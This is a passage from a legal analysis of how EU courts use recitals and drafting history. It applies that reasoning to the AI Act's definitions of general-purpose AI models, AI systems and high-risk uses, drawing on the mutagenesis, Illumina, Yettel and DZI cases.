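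The Court reached the result Krämer wanted. It began with the rule that exemptions must be read strictly, and found that the general word "mutagenesis" did not conclusively show which techniques the lawmakers had meant to exempt. It therefore turned to recital 17 and held that the exemption covers only techniques that meet both of the recital's conditions. The directive's purpose supported this reading. The Court noted that the new techniques could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and could produce modified varieties much faster than the random methods. Exempting all mutagenesis techniques would therefore undermine the protection of health and the environment and conflict with the precautionary principle, which allows lawmakers and authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists have established how large it is.

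The outcome dismayed plant scientists, but some lawyers were not surprised. Vives-Vallés and Collonnier (2020), in *The Judgment of the CJEU of 25 July 2018 on Mutagenesis*, found that earlier legal analyses had anticipated most of the reasoning, and that the Court seldom relies on a law's history the way Bobek did. They still thought the result was open to scientific objections.

In a less noticed part of the ruling, the Court held that member states may regulate organisms made with the older techniques, because the directive exempts those organisms and does not regulate them. National rules must still respect EU law, including the free movement of goods. Vives-Vallés and Collonnier warn that this could hinder trade in varieties that breeders have sold for decades. A developer that successfully argues that its model falls outside the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model might face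 a similar problem if member states then tried to regulate the model themselves. It would answer that the AI Act, unlike the directive's exemption, is meant to settle the matter for the whole EU.

### What the 2023 judgment changed

The 2018 judgment referred to techniques that had "appeared or have been mostly developed" since 2001, and the Conseil d'État treated 2001 as a cut-off date. In 2020 it decided that random mutagenesis *in vitro*, in which breeders treat plant cells in a dish and grow a whole plant from them, was too recent for the exemption. The French government did not carry out the decision, partly because the Commission opposed separate rules for treating cells and treating whole plants. The farmers' union and the associations then asked the Conseil d'État for a financial penalty, and it sent a new question to the Court of Justice.

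In its answer, *Confédération paysanne II* (C-688/21), the Court again found the wording inconclusive and turned to recital 17 (expert opinion for BfN, Germany's nature conservation agency, 2023). But this time it asked what a technique does to the genes instead of when breeders began to use it. According to the Court's press release, *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), a modified version of an old technique loses the exemption if its new features are likely to cause genetic changes of a different kind, or at a different rate, than the old one. Other modifications do not remove the exemption, which would otherwise become pointless. Applying an old technique to cells grown in a dish does not by itself remove it either. The directive leaves other techniques that involve such cultures outside its controls, and the Court took this as a sign that lawmakers had not considered the cultures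 decisive.

The 2023 judgment is the better guide to how the Court might treat a recital about technology. Recital 17 described the techniques that lawmakers knew, and the Court turned that description into a test based on effects, which judges can apply to techniques that nobody had foreseen.

### How lawmakers responded

The Council asked the Commission in 2019 to study the consequences of the first judgment. The Commission's study, published in 2021, concluded that the GMO rules were not fit for regulating certain gene-edited plants. One reason was that laboratories sometimes cannot tell an edited plant from one that mutated naturally. The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted them in June 2026 as the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026).

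The regulation exempts edited plants from the GMO rules if they could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must meet criteria that include limits on the size and number of its genetic changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as a move from regulating how breeders made a plant to regulating its final genetic make-up. Herbicide-tolerant plants, which prompted the French case, do not qualify. According to the European Commission, the new rules apply from 17 July 2028 and the old ones remain in force until then. The 2018 reading of a single word will therefore have governed gene-edited crops for almost ten years.

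The lawmakers said they put criteria in the regulation for legal certainty. They did much the same with "safety component" in the AI Act, and much faster, about two years after adopting the Act. Even so, a company that loses a case over a recital cannot count on a quick correction.

### Choosing a meaning or adding a condition

*Nilsson* and *Confédération paysanne* suggest that a court can use a recital to choose between meanings that the article's words allow, but not to add a condition, exception or duty to the article.

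It is debatable whether the Court passed this test in 2018. The exemption covered "mutagenesis" subject to one express condition, and the Court's answer contained two more, conventional use and a long safety record. On Bobek's reading, the Court added these to the text, because a general word is not unclear merely because it covers many things. In the Court's defence, a technical term can mean the practice that specialists knew when lawmakers used it, and in 2001 breeders practised random mutagenesis. On that view, the recital identifies which meaning the lawmakers intended. Both readings are reasonable, so the test depends heavily on first deciding that the wording is inconclusive, and the Court explained that decision in a single sentence.

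The recital in this case was also easier to use because it agreed with the directive's purpose and narrowed an exemption, and the Court reads exemptions strictly anyway. A recital that extended a duty or conflicted with one of the law's aims would have less support.

Recital 97 is the clearest case in the AI Act where a recital may add a rule that the articles don't contain. Lawmakers wrote there that the model duties should not apply to some models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, but no article contains that exemption in those terms. Recitals 98 and 99 carry less of this risk because they concern words that are in the definition.

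### Recital 98 and the billion parameters

According to recital 98, the number of parameters is one possible way to determine how general a model is. Under the same recital, a model with at least a billion parameters "should be considered" general and competent at many different tasks if it was trained on a lot of data using large-scale self-supervision. In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting hidden or upcoming parts of its data, without people labelling the right answers.

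A court could safely rely on the first of these statements. The term "significant generality" leaves open what counts as evidence of generality, and the recital supplies one kind, the model's size, which nothing in the article excludes. Annex XIII, which is binding, also lists the number of parameters among the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk.

The second statement is harder, because it reads like a rule. Suppose the AI Office told a developer that its model was general-purpose simply because it had two billion parameters and the right kind of training. The office could cite *Confédération paysanne* and argue that the wording is inconclusive, that the lawmakers clarified it in a recital, and that the Court should follow the clarification. It could add that "should be considered" does not signal hesitation, since EU drafters conventionally write "should" in recitals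 where they write "shall" in articles.

The developer would have the better arguments, at least against an automatic rule. The definition requires a model that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". If a large model cannot do that, using a recital to bring it within the definition would override the article. Lawmakers also put a number in an article when they wanted it to have legal effect. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the billion-parameter figure appears only in a recital. The EU institutions' own drafting manual, the *Joint Practical Guide*, states that recitals must not contain rules. Recital 97 also bases the definition on "key functional characteristics", meaning what a model can do, and size is at most a sign of that.

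The figure is therefore most defensibly used as evidence that the developer can rebut. A formal presumption would shift the burden of proof, which probably requires an article rather than a recital. But the practical difference may be small, because the developer knows its model best and a court may be unsympathetic if it offers no tests of its own. Zalando, for example, lost its case on user numbers because it could not separate out the customers it wanted to exclude.

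ESM3, a family of models that generate and analyse proteins, shows how much could depend on this. Its versions range from 1.4 to 98 billion parameters. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU should regulate ESM3 because it could make some steps towards a biological weapon easier, and notes that even the smallest version exceeds the figure in recital 98. ESM3 can design new sequences, predict structures and label functions, but it is unclear whether these are a "wide range of distinct tasks" or several parts of one task.

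The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models lead to a different result. They replace the parameter count with an indicative criterion that a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3's training at about 10^24 operations, but the model does not produce human language and so fails the second condition. Neither the guidelines nor the recital binds the courts. The recital has one advantage, which is that Parliament and the Council adopted it along with the Act, whereas the guidelines contain only the Commission's view. A competitor or a public interest group could use the recital to argue that the Commission has read the definition too narrowly. The Commission could reply that it is following the article, which makes competence at many tasks the test, and that language is a better sign of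 that competence than size.

Providers should fail if they argue that recital 98 excludes models with fewer than a billion parameters from the general-purpose category. Some language models can now be compressed to a few hundred million parameters and still translate, summarise and answer questions. The recital only concerns models above a billion parameters, and under it parameter count is one indicator among others. Treating a billion as a minimum would add a condition that the article lacks.

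The recital also leaves out many models because of how developers trained them. The speech model that transcribes ninety languages may well have more than a billion parameters, but if its developer trained it mainly on recordings paired with transcripts, the training was not self-supervised and recital 98 does not cover the model. The court would have to decide from the article alone whether transcribing Finnish and transcribing Thai are distinct tasks.

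### Recital 99 and the typical example

Recital 99 describes large generative AI models as "a typical example" of a general-purpose model, because they allow flexible generation of content, such as text, audio, images or video, that can readily serve many different tasks. For a large chatbot model, the recital confirms what the article makes clear. It is more useful for image generators, whose developers could argue that these models perform only one task, making pictures. The AI Office could answer that drawing a logo, a floor plan and a medical illustration are distinct tasks. The article allows both readings, but the recital supports the second, since lawmakers mentioned images when they explained why generative models are general. A court could rely on the recital to choose that reading without adding anything to the definition.

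A court could not treat the recital's example of large generative models as a complete definition of a general-purpose model. The word "typical" allows for exceptions, so a model that can only continue piano pieces would not count as general-purpose just because it is large and generative. A model that generates nothing could still qualify if it met the article's conditions.

Whether recital 99 counts against ESM3 is a closer question. Qureshi and colleagues think its list of text, audio, images and video suggests that lawmakers had models involving human language in mind. That may be a fair guess about what lawmakers were thinking in 2023, but the words "such as" keep the list open, and the reason they gave is flexibility across tasks. After the 2023 mutagenesis judgment, a court might well ask whether a protein model has that flexibility rather than whether lawmakers had pictured one.

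Annex XIII, which is binding, also weakens the argument from language. It lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission may consider when it designates a general-purpose model as having systemic risk, so lawmakers expected at least some general-purpose models to handle them. ESM3's provider could still answer that lawmakers meant language models that can also read DNA, and neither recital rules that out.

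## What the drafting history can prove

ESM3's provider needs evidence if it wants to argue that lawmakers meant only models that handle human language. The obvious source is the drafting history (the proposals, amendments and negotiating texts that preceded the adopted law), which EU lawyers often call *travaux préparatoires*. The EU courts now consult these documents fairly often, but they do not treat all of them as good evidence. The AI Act's public record is also thinnest for the final weeks of negotiation, when lawmakers settled the rules on models.

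### When earlier drafts count

In its first decades the Court of Justice rarely relied on drafting history, partly because so little of it was public. The states that founded the European Economic Community in 1957 kept their negotiating papers closed, and Hans Kutscher, a president of the Court, held that judges could not base an interpretation on documents the public could not read. It was also unclear whose intention the drafts would reveal. Advocate General Jean-Pierre Warner pointed out in 1976 that members of the Council may agree on a text without agreeing on what it means.

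Frick and Schønberg (2003) found that drafting history had become significantly more important in the EU courts. They attributed this partly to more detailed legislation and better preparatory documents.

Drafts are most useful when a judge can compare a proposal with the adopted text. In 1997, in *Badische Erfrischungs-Getränke* (C-17/96), the Court of Justice had to decide whether water must have properties favourable to health to count as "natural mineral water". The Commission's proposal had mentioned such properties, but the directive the Council adopted did not. The Court concluded that the Council had not intended to make them a condition.

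Sometimes the documents also explain why drafters preferred one term to another. The Lisbon Treaty made it easier for private parties to challenge a "regulatory act", and in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (T-18/10) Inuit groups tried to use the new rule against an EU law restricting trade in seal products. The General Court held in 2011 that laws are not regulatory acts. It relied partly on a note showing that the treaty's drafters had rejected the phrase "an act of general application" because they wanted to keep the stricter conditions for challenging legislation. The Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2013.

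The Court gives much less weight to statements that never made it into the law. In *Antonissen* (C-292/89, 1991), it held that a declaration in the Council's minutes, which said people seeking work in another member state would have at least three months to find it, had no legal significance because the wording of the legislation did not refer to it. In *Leffler* (C-443/03, 2005), it refused to let a commentator's account of a regulation's drafting history override an interpretation that made the regulation effective. A company could therefore argue more effectively from Parliament's published amendments to the AI Act than from a negotiator's memoirs.

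### Why the last stage leaves few traces

The early stages of EU lawmaking are well documented. The Commission publishes its proposal with an explanatory memorandum, Parliament votes on amendments in public, and the Council usually publishes its position. Most of the bargaining then happens in "trilogues", closed meetings in which small teams from Parliament and the Council negotiate a compromise with the Commission's help. They work from a table that sets the three institutions' texts side by side, with a fourth column for the compromise.

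The General Court has made these papers easier to obtain through a series of cases, several of them brought by Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official. In 2018 the court held that Parliament could not refuse access to the compromise column as a matter of course. It later applied similar reasoning to the Council's working groups, where national officials prepare the Council's position. Agence Europe's *EU Council must grant access on request to documents* reports that the judges did not accept the papers' "technical" nature as a reason to withhold them.

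De Capitani won another case in October 2025, over two documents from negotiations on asylum and migration. According to the General Court's *Report for the Hearing* (2025), the Council had refused access in order to protect its decision-making process. The court annulled the refusal but did not require the Council to publish such documents on its own initiative, as Agence Europe's *EU General Court upholds Council's decision not to publish directly legislative documents* explains.

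A company in a dispute over the AI Act can therefore ask for the negotiating tables. They would probably show when a word changed, but tables of competing texts rarely include the reason, which is what made the note in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* so useful.

### How the Commission lost *Illumina*

*Illumina v Commission* (C-611/22 P), decided on 3 September 2024, shows how the Court of Justice combines drafting history with its other interpretive tools when the Commission has read its own powers broadly. In September 2020 Illumina, a US maker of gene-sequencing equipment, agreed to buy Grail, a US developer of blood tests for early cancer detection, for about $8 billion. EU and national merger rules generally apply only when companies' turnover exceeds set thresholds. Grail had no turnover anywhere, so the companies did not have to notify the deal in any member state.

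The Commission worried that large companies could buy promising start-ups without review because the start-ups had little revenue. It turned to Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states ask it to examine "any concentration" below the EU thresholds that affects trade between them and threatens competition on their territory. Until then the Commission had discouraged national authorities from referring deals they could not review themselves. In 2017 it had said the article existed to make up for some countries' lack of merger control, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illumina/GRAIL* (2024).

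The Commission announced its wider reading on 11 September 2020, ten days before the companies made their deal public, according to *Illumina & GRAIL v/ Commission* (Schwager, 2024), a presentation by a Commission official. The Commission then invited national authorities to refer the deal. France did so in March 2021, five other countries joined the request, and the Commission accepted it.

Illumina completed its purchase of Grail in August 2021 without waiting for approval. The Commission prohibited the merger in 2022, fined Illumina €432 million in 2023 for going ahead early, and ordered it to give up Grail. These measures all depended on the Commission's reading of one sentence in Article 22, which the General Court had meanwhile endorsed.

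#### Wording and history

According to Macfarlanes' *Illumina/GRAIL*, the Court of Justice agreed that "any concentration", read plainly, allowed a member state to refer any merger. That reading favoured the Commission, but the Court also looked beyond the wording. Clear and precise wording limits interpretation, as in *Mensing II*, but judges may use other methods to establish the exact scope of a provision that only "appears to be clear", and the referral provision was short and general.

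On appeal, Grail submitted preparatory documents that it had not shown the General Court. The Commission objected because appeals are limited to points of law. Norton Rose Fulbright explains that the Court admitted the documents because they bear on the law's meaning, which is not a purely factual matter. Judges may even look up such documents on their own initiative, according to the Court of Justice's *Selection of Major Judgments*. A party that finds a helpful AI Act draft late in a case could therefore still use it on appeal.

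The Court also examined official consultation papers from 1996 and 2001. It found no sign that lawmakers meant to let countries with merger rules refer deals that fell outside those rules, or to make up for rigid turnover thresholds. Lawyers call Article 22 the "Dutch clause" because the Netherlands was among the countries without merger control when lawmakers wrote the original version in 1989.

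Cleary Gottlieb, which represented Illumina, goes further in *Illumina/GRAIL* (2024) and says the drafting history contradicts the General Court's conclusions. In its own summary, the Court more cautiously describes a lack of evidence for the Commission's reading. Silence in the drafting history would not usually prove that lawmakers rejected an idea, but here the Commission was claiming a power and needed more than one broad phrase to support that claim.

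#### Context and purpose

The history mattered more in the next steps, because it helped the Court identify the article's purpose. The Court found two aims: to allow review of harmful mergers in countries with no merger control, and to spare companies from filing in several countries when the Commission could examine the deal once. It had no evidence that the article was also meant to catch every harmful merger that the thresholds missed.

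The regulation also contains a simplified procedure for revising the thresholds. The Court held that if the thresholds let too many mergers through, only the EU legislature may change them or add a safeguard, and the Commission may not do so by reinterpreting a different article. Member states could lower their own thresholds. The Court also relied on legal certainty. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), companies must be able to determine easily whether they have to notify a merger and to whom. Under the Commission's reading, they might have had to approach every national authority informally to find out.

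The Court annulled the decisions to take the case, and three days later the Commission withdrew the prohibition, the order to give up Grail and the fine. By then Illumina had spun Grail off.

#### What a developer could take from it

Suppose the AI Office read "general-purpose AI model" broadly to cover a new kind of AI that worried it. The developer could cite *Illumina* and point out that the AI Act already has a way to keep up with technology. The Commission may amend the computing threshold and the criteria for systemic risk through delegated acts, which are follow-up rules that Parliament or the Council can block. It has no such power over the definition of a general-purpose model, so changing that definition would be up to the lawmakers.

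This argument works well against a reading that stretches the definition, but less well against one that only applies its open words to something new. In *Illumina*, the Commission's reading got around numerical thresholds that companies relied on. The definition of a general-purpose model has no such threshold, and "a wide range of distinct tasks" leaves room for the regulator's judgement. A developer would also need a drafting history as helpful as Grail's, and the AI Act's is less clear.

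### How the AI Act's terms changed

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft classified AI systems mainly by their intended use. Smuha (2025) notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Such models fit badly into the draft because they have no single intended use. Each later text dealt with this differently.

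| Date | Text | Term | Main elements of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None | None |
| December 2022 | Council's position | "General purpose AI system" | The provider intends it to perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition or translation |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | "Foundation model" | Trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks |
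| June 2024 | Adopted Act | "General-purpose AI model" | Displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks |

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the product had little influence on the Council's definition. Parliament's position came after ChatGPT had become famous. It put the new duties mainly on foundation models, although Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that it also defined a "general purpose AI system".

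The rules on these models were among the hardest to agree on. Several governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, resisted Parliament's approach. Negotiators made progress on 24 October 2023 but planned another round for 6 December, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. They reached a deal on 8 December after about 36 hours of talks. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* says negotiators resolved the dispute by creating two tiers of rules, the stricter one for "high-impact" models.

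The Council was still using the term "foundation model" the day after the talks ended. Its press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), described foundation models as large systems able to "competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". Parliament's announcement on the same day called them "GPAI models", short for general-purpose AI models. Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* pointed out at the time that the agreed wording was not yet public. The full text that member states' ambassadors approved on 2 February 2024 used "general-purpose AI model" and no longer mentioned foundation models.

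The presumption based on 10^25 training operations also came out of these closed talks. None of the three institutions' published starting positions contained it, so they would give a court little help in working out why lawmakers chose that figure.

### Did the new name widen the category?

The AI Office, or a competitor who wanted a wide reading, could argue that lawmakers considered the term "foundation model" and deliberately chose a broader one. Researchers use "foundation model" for models trained on very large and varied data, whereas "general-purpose" describes what a model can do, however its developer built it. Gstrein and colleagues suggest that the flexibility of the final definition may have persuaded the legislators.

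The change of name by itself proves little, and a court would probably give it very little weight. Parliament and the Council used different names on the same day to describe the same deal, and the Council's description of foundation models is almost word for word the core of the adopted definition. Commentary such as Data Protection Report's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) also treated the terms as interchangeable. Before the deal, Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, some of whom worked for the Commission, had compared the institutions' drafts and concluded that a foundation model was best defined by its general-purpose capabilities. There also seems to be no official note explaining the choice, like the one in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami*.

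The conditions inside the definitions are better evidence. In Parliament's version, a model had to be trained on broad data at scale and designed for generality. In the adopted version, large-scale training is only an example of how a general-purpose model may come about, and the developer's design no longer matters. Following *Badische Erfrischungs-Getränke*, the AI Office could argue that a provider cannot escape the definition by showing that it trained its model on narrow data or never meant it to be general. This argument is reasonable, but the dropped conditions came from Parliament's position alone, so their removal may reflect a compromise rather than a decision that they were wrong. The argument also adds little, since the adopted wording leads to the same result without the drafting history.

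The same comparison can help a provider. Parliament's definition covered models that others could adapt to many tasks, whereas the adopted one requires a model that can itself perform them competently. Some models only convert sentences into lists of numbers, which other companies use to build search engines or spam filters. Such a model could arguably have been a foundation model under Parliament's text, but it is harder to say that it competently performs a wide range of tasks on its own. Lawmakers may therefore have narrowed the category in this respect while widening it in another.

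The Council's earlier text listed speech recognition among the generally applicable functions that could make a system general-purpose. The adopted Act omits that list, and a provider's intention to use a system for one such function is no longer enough to make it general-purpose. The developer of the speech model that transcribes ninety languages could argue that its model would have passed the Council's test, but that lawmakers replaced that test with one that requires many distinct tasks. The AI Office could answer that the Council was defining systems, not models, so the two tests were never alternatives. A court would probably find the developer's point helpful but not decisive, because it does not settle whether transcribing each language counts as a distinct task.

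### Did lawmakers mean only language models?

A developer of a protein or robotics model would argue instead that the rules respond to ChatGPT and should cover only models like it. Good evidence supports the first claim. Smuha writes that the spread of generative AI, especially after ChatGPT's launch, prompted the EU to add duties for model providers, and Gstrein and colleagues say that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators.

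*Illumina* is the developer's best precedent. The Court used the history of Article 22 of the Merger Regulation to identify the problem lawmakers had set out to solve, which was that some countries had no merger control, and refused to extend the article to a different problem. The developer would argue that chatbots were the equivalent problem for the AI Act.

The drafting documents do not support the comparison. The Council's 2022 definition, which it drafted largely before ChatGPT appeared, already covered image recognition and pattern detection. Its 2023 press release gave video and images as examples alongside text. Lawmakers could have limited the rules to language by writing "language model", but none of the three institutions adopted a definition that did so at any stage. The developer also has no recital that limits the definition to language, whereas a limiting recital decided the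 mutagenesis case.

An account of the negotiations by Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament who worked on the Act, also points away from a language-only reading. As Gstrein and colleagues summarise it, Parliament wanted to deal with problems early in a model's development, whatever its eventual use. After *Leffler*, though, a court would probably give little weight to an insider's account, whichever side it helped.

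Reading the definition through the events of 2022 and 2023 can also stop it from adapting. This is a common objection to using drafting history at all, and it is especially strong for a definition that lawmakers based on capabilities. The argument from ChatGPT could still help the Commission defend treating language generation as an indicator in its guidelines, because it shows that such models were the lawmakers' main concern. It would be much harder to use the argument to exclude a protein model that met every condition in the article.

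## "AI system" and "high-risk" in the first cases before the Court

The first questions to the Court of Justice about the AI Act came from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria, in one dispute over telephone bills and another involving a road accident. They concern AI systems and the high-risk rules, and nobody has yet asked the Court what a general-purpose AI model is. The high-risk rules apply only if the software is an "AI system" under Article 3(1) and its intended use puts it in a high-risk category. In both cases, it is doubtful that the software meets either condition.

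### What makes software an "AI system"

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. Most of these elements exclude very little. Nearly all software runs on a machine, serves some objective and produces output that can affect its surroundings. Adaptiveness is optional, because the article uses "may", and the autonomy condition excludes only tools that a person operates entirely by hand. Whether software counts as an AI system therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "infers".

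Recital 12 gives "infer" a narrower meaning than it has in everyday language, in which a thermostat could be said to infer that a room is cold. Under the recital, inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling, and the definition of an AI system should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The recital mentions machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which a program draws conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The boundary is hard to draw because people also write the rules in a knowledge-based system.

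The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude four kinds of software: programs that improve or speed up established mathematical methods; basic data processing, such as an ordinary spreadsheet; programs that use classical rules of thumb, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a formula; and very simple predictions, such as estimating a support desk's waiting time from the past average. The guidelines include early medical expert systems that reach a diagnosis from doctors' encoded knowledge. It is hard to see why a program that applies doctors' rules infers while one that applies chess players' rules does not. The Commission itself warned that no list can automatically settle which systems meet the definition.

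The guidelines are less convincing on linear and logistic regression, which they mention among the established methods. Logistic regression fits a formula to past data to estimate a probability, for example that a borrower will default. The Commission accepted that such models can infer, but excluded them because, in its view, they do not go beyond basic data processing. That phrase comes from recital 12, and a recital cannot exempt software that meets the article's test. The exclusion also fits badly with Annex III, which lists AI systems that establish people's credit scores. Lenders have long used logistic regression to calculate those scores, so a wide exclusion would remove much of what that entry covers. The Commission could answer that it meant to exclude only software that helps with optimisation, not regression models that score people, and the passage can be read that way.

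The European Commission draws the same boundary in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In its view, an online tool that matches voters with parties is not an AI system if it uses only a fixed questionnaire and fixed scoring.

### *Yettel*: automated telephone bills

Yettel, a mobile phone company, took a customer to court over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog, the customer argued that Yettel's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86 of the AI Act. That article gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and rely on a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

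In November 2024 the Sofia court sent the Court of Justice 17 questions, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). It asked whether a customer may learn which algorithm calculates the bills and what data it uses, and whether a judge may demand the source code and review automated bills. It also asked whether a company that uses such a system must involve lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards". The court cited recitals 7 and 8 and an article on voluntary codes of conduct for this idea, but neither the recitals nor the article can create such a duty.

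Seven of the questions ask how much compensation Yettel could charge for ending the contract early, and whether it could use the standard monthly fee when the customer had signed up at a promotional one. None of the seven mentions AI or automation. Consumer law probably offers the customer more than the AI Act does. The NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026) explains that in October 2026 the Court held in *Digi România* (C-872/24) that national courts may declare disproportionate early termination fees in telecoms contracts unfair.

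The argument from Article 86 faces two obstacles. A program that multiplies minutes by a tariff carries out rules that people wrote, so it is probably not an AI system. If Yettel's program did use machine learning, it would still have to be on the high-risk list in Annex III. A court can read an existing entry generously, but Annex III has no entry for telephone bills. The Commission treats the list as exhaustive, and under the Act it can add uses only through delegated acts.

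The customer may have a better claim to an explanation under data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Parsa, a researcher and lawyer in Brussels, sees *Yettel* as a sign that data protection, contract law and the regulation of algorithms increasingly overlap.

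The Court has not answered the Article 86 questions. The Sofia court referred the same dispute again in July 2025, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the Court of Justice dismissed that request in December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible. The Sofia judges had given too little information about why they needed an answer and how the EU provisions related to Bulgarian law. The dismissal does not settle what Article 86 means, and a national court can refer the questions again with a fuller explanation. It is less clear what happened to the original request. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) still described it in May 2026 as one of two references on the Act before the Court, and no ruling on it had come to light by early December.

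### *DZI*: the software behind an expert's report

*DZI* (C-245/25) is a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. The Sofia court intends to base its judgment on an expert's report. The expert used software that automatically simulates a road accident from data he entered, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* adds that the software was not meant for the EU market, and that the expert adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations against his professional knowledge. The case still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

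The Sofia court asked ten questions. One is whether such software is high-risk, and six concern how far the expert must verify and explain its results. Another is about Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans cartels and has no obvious connection to accident simulation software. The other two are about timing.

The Sofia court described the software as a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". Only the second half of that description points to an AI system, because a pocket calculator also generates automated outcomes. A traditional accident simulator uses equations written by engineers to apply the laws of motion to speeds, weights and skid marks. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a physics simulation stays outside the definition even if machine learning speeds it up or estimates some of the inputs.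 A program that had learned from thousands of past collisions how to reconstruct a new one would be much easier to classify as an AI system. The Sofia court would have to find out how the program works, which may be difficult if the developer is outside the EU and treats the code as a trade secret.

### Does the expert act for the court?

If the simulator is an AI system, the relevant entry is point 8(a) of Annex III. It covers systems "intended to be used by a judicial authority or on their behalf" to help that authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. EU Law Radar argues that, on a literal reading, the simulator is not high-risk, because a court-appointed expert is not a judicial authority and did not buy the simulator to interpret law.

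The words "or on their behalf" make the literal reading less certain. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission considers that a court-appointed expert may sometimes act on behalf of the court. The expert must carry out a specific task from the court under its instructions and procedural control. An expert does not qualify merely because the report may be used in the proceedings, and experts appointed by the parties fall outside the entry. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software.

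Another textual problem is that point 8(a) refers to "facts and the law", whereas an accident simulator deals only with facts. The Commission treats researching and interpreting as one activity and applying the law as another, and considers help with either sufficient, but that doesn't quite settle whether help with the facts alone is enough. In the draft's examples, a program that transcribes hearings is not covered, and neither is one that arranges the evidence in chronological order, because neither evaluates the material. A simulator that determines which car crossed the centre line does evaluate the evidence, so on this approach it looks more like a covered system than an excluded one.

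The word "intended" is the main obstacle to a wide reading. Under the Act, the provider's intended purpose decides whether a system falls within Annex III, and the provider must assess this before the system reaches the market. A company that sells accident software to engineers outside the EU can hardly have intended it for Bulgarian judges. Article 25 offers a way around this, because anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. In *DZI* that person could be the expert. He would then need a risk management system and technical documentation for a program that someone else wrote, which few experts could manage. The Court might well treat that as a reason to read the entry more narrowly.

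#### The argument from recital 61

The argument for a wide reading is based on the law's purpose. According to Recital 61, lawmakers put judicial AI on the high-risk list to address "the risks of potential biases, errors and opacity". EU Law Radar doubts that those risks depend on who runs the software, since the output ends up in the same judgment. An error in the simulation could decide the case whether the judge or the expert ran it, and a judge who lacks the expert's training is less likely to notice the error.

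But the same argument would also cover software used by the parties' own experts and lawyers, whose reports and briefs can influence a judgment too. Recital 61 does not go that far, because it repeats the article's limit to systems used by a judicial authority or on its behalf. A court could use the recital to read "on behalf" broadly, but not to ignore the phrase. The Commission's distinction between court-appointed and party-appointed experts also has a practical basis, since the other side has a strong incentive to attack a party's expert, while judges tend to trust the expert they chose themselves.

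If the Court reaches the question, it seems most likely to adopt a test close to the Commission's, because that test serves the recital's purpose and stays within the wording. The Sofia judges would then have to decide what the software's provider intended, so a wide reading of "on behalf" could still leave this program outside the high-risk rules.

### Can the *SCHUFA* reasoning carry over?

EU Law Radar suggests that the Court could borrow from *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the 2023 judgment on credit scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The company SCHUFA argued that it took no decisions, because it only calculated the probability that someone would repay and the bank decided whether to lend.

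The Court rejected that division of labour. The regulation does not define "decision", and a recital indicates that the term may include a measure affecting a person, so the Court read it as covering the calculation of a score. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank could not explain the score to the applicant because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it would not have made a decision. The Court therefore ruled that a score counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly on" it.

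In *DZI*, the question would be whether the judge draws strongly on a simulation that neither the judge nor the expert produced. EU Law Radar concludes that the expert's signature on the report would then prove very little. The comparison is attractive because judges often depend on experts as heavily as banks do on scores.

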